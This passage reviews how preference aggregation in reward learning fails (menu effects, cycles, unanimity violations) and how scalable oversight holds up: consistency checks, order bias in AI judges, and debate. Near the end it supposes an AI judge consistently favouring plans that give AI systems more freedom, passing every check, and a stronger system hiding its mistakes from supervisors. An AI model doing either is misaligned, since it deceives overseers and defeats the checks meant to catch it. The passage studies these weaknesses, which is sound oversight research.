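Menu effects can reverse a learned reward even when every labeler has fixed preferences. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), 60% of people prefer one of two kinds of response, 40% prefer the other, and nobody cares which response of their preferred kind they get.

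1. A labeler sees one response of each kind. The popular one wins 60% of the time, and the reward model gives it the higher score.
2. The developer adds another response of the popular kind. The 60% now split evenly between two equivalent responses, so each wins 30% of the time and the unpopular one wins 40%.
3. The reward model assumes constant odds between any two responses. It therefore reads 40% against 30% as a preference for the unpopular response, and gives it a score 0.29 higher.
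4. Training makes the chatbot write the kind of response that most people like less.

The researchers tested this with one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the labelers, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. It chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether it saw two answers or four.

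A small reward model trained on 800 pairs gave GPT-4's answer the higher score almost every time and correctly predicted about 70% of the choices on test pairs. Another reward model, trained on 800 menus that each had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, usually scored GPT-3.5's answer higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%. Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts. They did not test human labelers, whose preferences among similar answers may be less evenly spread.

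The reversal depends on how the developer asks the question. The table shows the same reasoning for labelers who prefer informative answers 70% of the time.

| Informative answers on the menu | Concise answers | Each informative answer wins | Each concise answer wins | Learned gap in favor of informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2 | 35% | 15% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1 | 23% | 30% | −0.25 |
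| 1 | 3 | 70% | 10% | 1.95 |

The learned reward gap between informative and concise answers equals the true gap minus the logarithm of the ratio of informative to concise answers. With three informative answers and one concise answer, the learned reward ranks the concise kind higher whenever less than 75% of people prefer the informative kind, even if a majority do.

A good starting model makes the problem worse. Suppose a chatbot already writes the popular kind of response 80% of the time and the developer samples four responses per menu. In menus that contain both kinds, the popular kind then makes up 66% of the responses on average. If only 60% of people prefer it, it loses to the less popular kind. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the trained chatbot will almost always write the less popular kind. Menus of two cannot cause this reversal, since a pair with both kinds always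 has one of each.

The researchers suggest that splitting a choice from a larger menu into several pairs may help, though they warn of other flaws, but it would not help in their own example. If the chosen answer counts as beating each of the others, a concise answer gets three wins over informative ones whenever it is chosen, while a chosen informative answer gets only one win over a concise one. Over ten menus, concise answers would be chosen three times and get nine wins, while informative answers would be chosen seven times and get seven. Full rankings avoid this problem, as in the bus example, and informative answers would win 70% of the comparisons.

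Some training methods go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, scores each response by the chatbot's own probability of writing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible phrasings to one with 100. The method makes each phrasing of the preferred idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other, so the chatbot expresses the preferred idea only 15 times out of 115, or 13% of the time. Since long messages have more possible phrasings, Xu and colleagues expect this method to favor them.

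### Pooling labelers who disagree

Combining several labelers' preferences to train a reward model can also create a cycle that no single labeler has. Suppose the three rankings from the earlier mixture example (A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B) belong to three different labelers. Each labeler would pass every transitivity test, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, when no pair is tied, some reward agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no such cycle. The result applies to any method that gives each response a single score, including Bradley–Terry.

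With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide labelers among the six rankings produce a cycle. A theorem shows that as the number of responses grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100%, even with only three labelers. It assumes that labelers draw rankings independently and that the responses' underlying strengths stay within a fixed range, so adding responses creates more close pairs. The theorem counts even a single cycle among thousands of responses. It therefore shows that a reward model is unlikely to fit the preferences perfectly with many responses, but gives little information about how many comparisons the model gets wrong.

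Even without a cycle, Bradley–Terry can fail to rank the majority's favorite first. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labelers rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. Three of the five prefer C to each rival, so Nash learning always outputs C. But A wins 7 of the 15 comparisons and C only 6, so the Bradley–Terry reward puts A first. Neither answer is clearly wrong, since two labelers rank C last and nobody ranks A below second. The example also shows that Nash learning doesn't always preserve minority preferences, because it mixes responses only when no response beats all the others by majority.

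**Unanimous preferences.** *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, can contradict a preference every labeler shares. In an example adapted from that paper, two thirds of labelers like responses to be long and polite, and one third want them short and don't care about politeness. The developer trains on all three pairs of responses A, B and C, and measures the features relative to C.

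| Response | Length | Politeness | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

The majority ranks the training responses A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A. Bradley–Terry therefore fits equal reward steps from C to B and from B to A. Length alone accounts for these steps, so politeness gets a weight of zero. Everyone prefers response D, which is slightly shorter and more polite than C, but the learned reward scores C higher.

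In the full proof, the training data include such near-copies, and the fit hardly changes if the copies are close enough. The theorem covers a broad family of convex loss functions. It also shows that a linear reward can contradict a complete majority ranking that some other linear reward would match. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found an incorrect value in the proof but say that the theorem still holds after it is corrected.

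Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that avoids both failures. It builds the ranking from the top down, giving priority to responses that beat the most others by majority vote. It places a response in a position only if a linear reward can rank it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule relies on the assumption that a linear reward also explains each labeler's own ranking.

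Making the reward model more flexible does not necessarily help. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that the learned reward can still contradict a preference shared by every labeler when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a one-layer neural network of fixed width with limits on its weights. The paper treats written principles as the labelers, so a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could receive the higher reward. Unanimity is more common among a few principles than among hundreds of people.

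Changing the training data can help. The same paper shows that, under certain assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the training pairs differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount. In the example above, the developer would need more pairs that differ mainly in politeness. Even with such a dataset, the reward may disagree with the majority.

These proofs show that failures are possible, but not how common they are in large reward models. If the scores are unrestricted and every pair has the same number of labels, Bradley–Terry ranks responses by total wins, which always respects a unanimous preference. A large neural network may come close to this on its training data, but nothing guarantees that it will respect unanimous preferences on new responses.

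Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms. They let each response's score deviate from the linear formula and find the smallest total deviation that satisfies both axioms. A new response has no fitted deviation, so the developer can score it only with the linear part, which may still violate the axioms. On a dataset that records each annotator's labels, a version of the method that also penalizes the linear part's violations produced 16% fewer such violations than linear Bradley–Terry.

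More detailed features can also expose disagreement that a cruder reward model hides. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts: information lost because the model can't tell responses apart, and contradictions that no single score can fit. A model that can't distinguish A from C gives them the same score, so the cycle through A, B and C does not arise. Once the model can distinguish them, it loses less information, but the error from contradictions grows.

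In the paper's experiments, including those on three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But a more detailed model can fit the data without using its extra features, so its best possible fit should be no worse. The rise in total error beyond that level must therefore come from limits on the scores or from imperfect training.

### Deleting contradictory labels

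Cycles don't fit a reward model, so a developer might delete the labels that cause them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried this on the training data for a small model judge. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, produced the labels by comparing pairs of responses from 14 chatbots, with each pair shown in both orders. For each question, the method finds groups of responses connected by a loop of verdicts, ranks the responses in each group by number of wins, and deletes the labels that contradict the ranking. About 80% of the labels remained.

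The researchers trained one judge on all the labels and another on those left after some were removed, then tested both on responses from seven other chatbots. The second judge was much more consistent, with 50.5% of responses caught in a preference loop compared with 64.3% for the first, but its agreement with people was only 0.6% higher.

Both loop figures overstate the number of cycles, because Yu and colleagues treat an order flip as a tie that can complete a loop. If a judge ranks seven responses perfectly but flips when comparing the best with the worst, all seven count as non-transitive.

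The repair is also severe. In a plain cycle of three responses, each has one win, so the method treats them all as tied and deletes all three verdicts. Nasipuri and colleagues instead drop only enough majority preferences to break every cycle, and never drop a unanimous one.

Filtering on a much larger scale, with a different criterion, has produced strong reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million. People checked a small part of the data with search engines and other tools, and language models labeled more pairs using those checked examples. For the rest, the researchers used agreement with earlier reward models to decide which pairs to keep and which to check further.

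The resulting reward models use plain Bradley–Terry training. The 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Careful selection and human checking can evidently improve a reward model a great deal even when it still gives each response a single score. The results don't show that removing cycles caused the improvement, because the filter wasn't designed to detect cycles.

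Both kinds of filter could erase real disagreement if a developer applied them to pooled human labels. In a pool where 60% of labelers prefer A to B, the correct reward gap is 0.41. If the developer keeps only the labels that agree with a reward model that favors A, every remaining label favors A, and the best-fitting gap becomes infinite. The ELSPR rule would delete every majority verdict from the three labelers with rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, although none of them made a mistake. Before deleting labels, the developer should check whether the contradiction occurs within one labeler's answers or only between labelers.

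### Modeling the bias instead

A developer who knows how a labeler is biased can often correct for the bias without collecting new labels. Suppose the 80/40 judge, which picks A 80% of the time when A is shown first and 40% when A is shown second, saw A first in 90% of pairs. Standard training learns a gap of 1.15 in favor of A. Adding a position term to the Bradley–Terry model recovers the true gap of 0.49 from the same labels, because the 10% of pairs with A second make it possible to estimate the position effect.

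In the Oppenheimer experiment, each of the three informative answers won about 23% of the time, which misled the reward model. A formula that treats the three as versions of one answer adds their wins and gets the correct result from the same labels, 70% against 30%. To use this formula, the developer has to know which answers are near-duplicates or estimate it from their similarity.

A known bias can reveal something about the size of the gap between two responses, which perfectly rational choices would not. Imagine a labeler without noise who picks the first response unless the second is better by more than one point. If the labeler picks A in both orders, A must be better by more than one point. If the choice changes with the order, the responses are within one point of each other. A rational labeler without noise would pick the better response every time, which shows only the direction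 of the gap. The biased labeler's choices don't show the direction on close pairs, but they do give information about size, which a reward model also needs.

These gains depend on estimating the position bias correctly. If the 80/40 judge always saw A first, ignoring position would give a gap of 1.39. A developer who wrongly assumed an equally strong bias toward the second response would correct in the wrong direction and get 2.29, even further from the true 0.49. Changing the prompt's layout can reverse which position a judge favors, as the summary experiments showed, so the developer should measure the bias with the prompt that produced the labels. Human labelers require more caution, because their biases may differ from person to person and change during a shift.

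## What the violations mean for supervising stronger AI systems

A developer can correct a labeler's known bias, and confirm that the correction helped, if someone knows the right answers to some of the questions. This gets harder as AI systems take on work that their supervisors cannot fully check, such as planning research. Researchers call methods for supervising such work scalable oversight. Order swaps, repeats and cycle checks need no answer key, so a weaker supervisor can still run them on the AI system and on the judge that supervises it.

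### Checking answers that nobody can grade

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes this idea. The supervisor asks several questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way. If the system's answers don't fit, at least one is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the true chances.

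Order swaps and cycle checks have the same form if one response really is better than another:

| Questions | What the correct answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| A against B, in both orders | the same response wins |
| A against B, B against C, A against C | no cycle |
| The chance that an event happens, and that it doesn't | they add up to 100% |
| A chess position and its mirror image | the same evaluation |

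Chess programs play better than any human, which made chess a natural place to try this. The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect the result. Leela's ratings of a position and its rotated or mirrored version differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The program ran deterministically, so noise cannot explain the differences.

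Letting Leela search eight times as many moves before rating each position reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling. A low violation rate on random questions therefore doesn't rule out serious mistakes that a deliberate search would find.

In the follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether contradictions predict real errors. They ran ten checks on language models' forecasts and compared the violations with the forecasts' Brier scores, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. One check requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q. Violations of this check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction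 markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the simpler check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. The checks also differ greatly, so a supervisor can't just pick a convenient one and treat it as a substitute for accuracy.

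### Order effects in judging research

If AI systems are to help with safety research, something has to judge their research plans. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can judge such plans. A model wrote up experiments from published machine-learning papers as plans, then made a copy of each plan with one deliberate flaw, such as an unfair comparison or leaked test data. The edit typically changed only 2% of the text. Judges had to choose the sounder plan in each of 1,858 pairs, and they saw every pair in both orders.

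Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 47% of pairs when the order was reversed, compared with 14% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was right in both orders on 43% of pairs and wrong in both on about 10%, so it was right about 81% of the time when its verdict stayed the same. Claude Opus 5, one of the two best models in the study, was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs.

These flip rates include noise, because each judge usually answered only once per order. They would also be lower on a broader set of pairs, since the researchers had removed pairs that several models solved in both orders. And the two plans in some pairs may be equally good. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, based on a sample checked by reviewers with graduate training in machine learning.

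When a judge was right in only one order, it was often the order with the original plan first. A judge that always picked the first plan would also be right in that order, but only by luck. To test this explanation, another model read the reasoning that 19 judges gave for 8,781 verdicts that were right in only one order. In 85.5% of them, the judge named the planted flaw and correctly explained its harm. In another 14.4%, the judge pointed to the altered part of the plan but gave a different reason.

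The judges usually recognized the flaw when the two plans were shown in one order but chose the flawed plan when the order was swapped. In one pair, a judge said that excluding certain failures from a win rate was a red flag, then praised the same exclusion after the swap. Judges also mistook extra detail or common practice for rigor.

When a judge's preference flips with the order of the two plans, the flip is useful to a supervisor because the judge's reasoning in one of the orders probably contains the right objection. On a harder subset of 896 pairs, giving judges separate critiques of both plans raised their accuracy without revealing that either plan was flawed. Telling them that one plan contained a flaw also helped, but a supervisor of real research wouldn't know that.

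### Where inconsistency enters a debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In the SAGE study's debates, by contrast, copies of one judge argued among themselves and often became less consistent. A judge that only listens to a debate still chooses between options, so the same axioms apply.

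Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and pick the guilty suspect. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study attributes this gap to speaking order, but it used only four stories, and in each one the same side always spoke first. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% between stories, so differences in difficulty between the stories could explain the whole gap.

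Running every story in both orders would separate the two explanations, but reversing a debate is harder than swapping two finished responses. If the debaters argue again in the new order, their arguments change too. If the researcher rearranges the old transcript, a rebuttal may come before the claim it answers. If both sides write their speeches for each round at the same time, the researcher can swap the speeches within a round without putting a rebuttal before its claim.

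*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, an older model, tended to favor the last speaker when judging debates. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that judges often had a position bias, which was stronger in debates than in other oversight methods.

**Number of options.** In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates between four teams. It always picked one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the last. The researchers suggest that the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody can reply. With four teams, swapping the speaking order once can't cancel this effect, so each team would have to speak in each position. Similar answers could also split the judge's support, as near-duplicates do on a menu.

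If a judge's preferences form a cycle, the answer a developer accepts can depend on the order of the debates. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in separate debates, and the developer chooses an answer by knockout tournament. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C, so the developer accepts C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A, so the developer accepts A.

Errors can also accumulate when each AI system, once approved, supervises a stronger one. If each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated a 51.7% success rate for such a chain of debates when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first supervisor. With that gap, the stronger side would win about 91% of direct contests.

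### Debate as a source of reward labels

Debate can also produce the labels that train an AI system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether it makes those labels more accurate. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, running on the same model, agreed or disagreed, and both argued their case to a weaker judge, which labeled the answer correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the proposer argued.

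The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with known answers. Its main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The last two columns below show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
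|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic spotted wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the arguments instead of checking them. With only five pairings, the researchers can't fully separate the effects of these two conditions from the effects of general differences in capability.

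In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy. These errors matter especially in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the critic's opening statement alone produced the same gain with less work.

The study measured accuracy, not consistency, and its main results include neither an order swap nor a repeat test. Its closest measure of consistency compares full debates with debates without rebuttals, which gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases in the successful pairings. If the judge's runs were independent, the same arithmetic that separates swaps from repeats implies that repeating a run would change the verdict in at most 1–6% of cases on average. Prompt wording mattered more, as a simpler judge prompt cut the gain in the first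 pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

A fuller test would swap the proposer's and critic's speeches within each round. Testers could also ask the judge whether an answer is right and, in a separate conversation, whether it is wrong, which would reveal any tendency to say yes.

Another approach leaves the judge little to decide. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two stronger models look for the exact point where they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. The weaker judge sees the discussion and gives the final answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. When the two models agree, the judge's order bias matters little, but the judge will also tend to accept their answer when it is wrong. The method assumes that the models are honest.

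### Mistakes that the checks miss

Consistency checks miss mistakes that are made the same way each time, and these may make up a larger share of all mistakes on harder work. For Zhang and colleagues' finance questions, the published counts imply that 48% of wrong answers were highly consistent on an introductory exam, 58% on a more advanced one, and 83% on calculations from financial tables. The table calculations were not multiple choice, so format may explain part of the increase.

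Raising the required consistency score from 0.8 to a perfect 1 barely reduced the share of answers that were consistent but wrong, from 5.24% to 5.05%. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring this share on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on consistency in a new field.

An AI system could also be consistent on purpose. A judge that always preferred plans giving AI systems more freedom would pass every order swap and cycle check, as would the labeler who always picks the longer response. Fluri and colleagues assume that consistency is easier when telling the truth, but a simple bias like this is also easy to apply consistently.

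Judges from different companies also shared mistakes in *Tampered ML*. On average, the three comparison models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, failed to pick the original plan in both orders on 31% of pairs. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on at most 53 of the 1,858 pairs, but they all failed on 290. Reviewers found a valid flaw in only about two thirds of the sampled pairs that all three failed, which still leaves roughly 190 shared mistakes. The overlap is partly because some flaws are harder to see than others.

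### Training a judge to pass

Even if more consistent judges tend to be more accurate, the available evidence suggests that training a judge for consistency, as in the proposal to penalize GARP violations, can remove its contradictions without making it more accurate.

As an easy substitute for training, Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. The rate of strong violations of the rule that the two probabilities add up to 100% fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the rate of violations between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the rate for Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

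Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusts a model's forecasts until related forecasts are consistent. It improved results on the checks it targeted, but did not reliably improve results on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks, even though its answers carry no information. They therefore warn that a model trained on a score from these checks could learn to raise the score without forecasting better. Like Andrews, they suggest having a second model search for new contradictions.

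Eliminating order effects can make judgments less accurate. Ebadian and colleagues had models score each research plan separately, so that order could not affect the result. On 1,000 pairs, every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate this way than when it compared the plans directly. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of training and also measure accuracy wherever answers are known.

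### Choosing between people and models

People's main advantage as supervisors is that their mistakes are less likely to come from the same training as the AI system's. When the question is what people want, their judgments are also the evidence itself, which a model judge can only imitate. But people are too slow and expensive to answer each question many times, and some questions are too hard for them. In the detective study, they chose correctly between two suspects only about 52% of the time. The researchers made the debates hard on purpose by picking the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed and including deliberately manipulative arguments in most debates.

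Model judges cost little enough to run that a developer can repeat every question, measure their inconsistency, and average out much of it. The errors that remain are a problem because the system being supervised may share them. Agreement between the judge and the system is therefore weaker evidence that both are right when the two are more closely related.

Judges' stated confidence isn't enough to show which verdicts to trust. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that model judges were overconfident about debates, while human judges were underconfident. But in the detective study, the most confident people were right less than half the time.

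A mixed panel can use models for the repeated questions and people for the cases the models can't settle. People should check a random sample of the consistent answers as well as the inconsistent ones, because most of the mistakes in the finance study were in consistent answers. In that study, a sample of 1,000 would have been enough to estimate the error rate among consistent answers to within about 1.5 percentage points.

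Panel members should give their verdicts before they discuss them. *When Order Matters* (2026) found that in discussions between models, speaking first gave a model more influence over the group's majority answer. Placing the strongest model last reduced both its influence and the group's accuracy.

Random checks work only if people can recognize a mistake. When they can't, the developer can plant known flaws in some of the work, as Ebadian and colleagues did, and count how many the panel misses. The same test shows which judges miss different flaws and are worth combining. The test's main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than the mistakes a stronger system makes on its own, or the ones it tries to hide.
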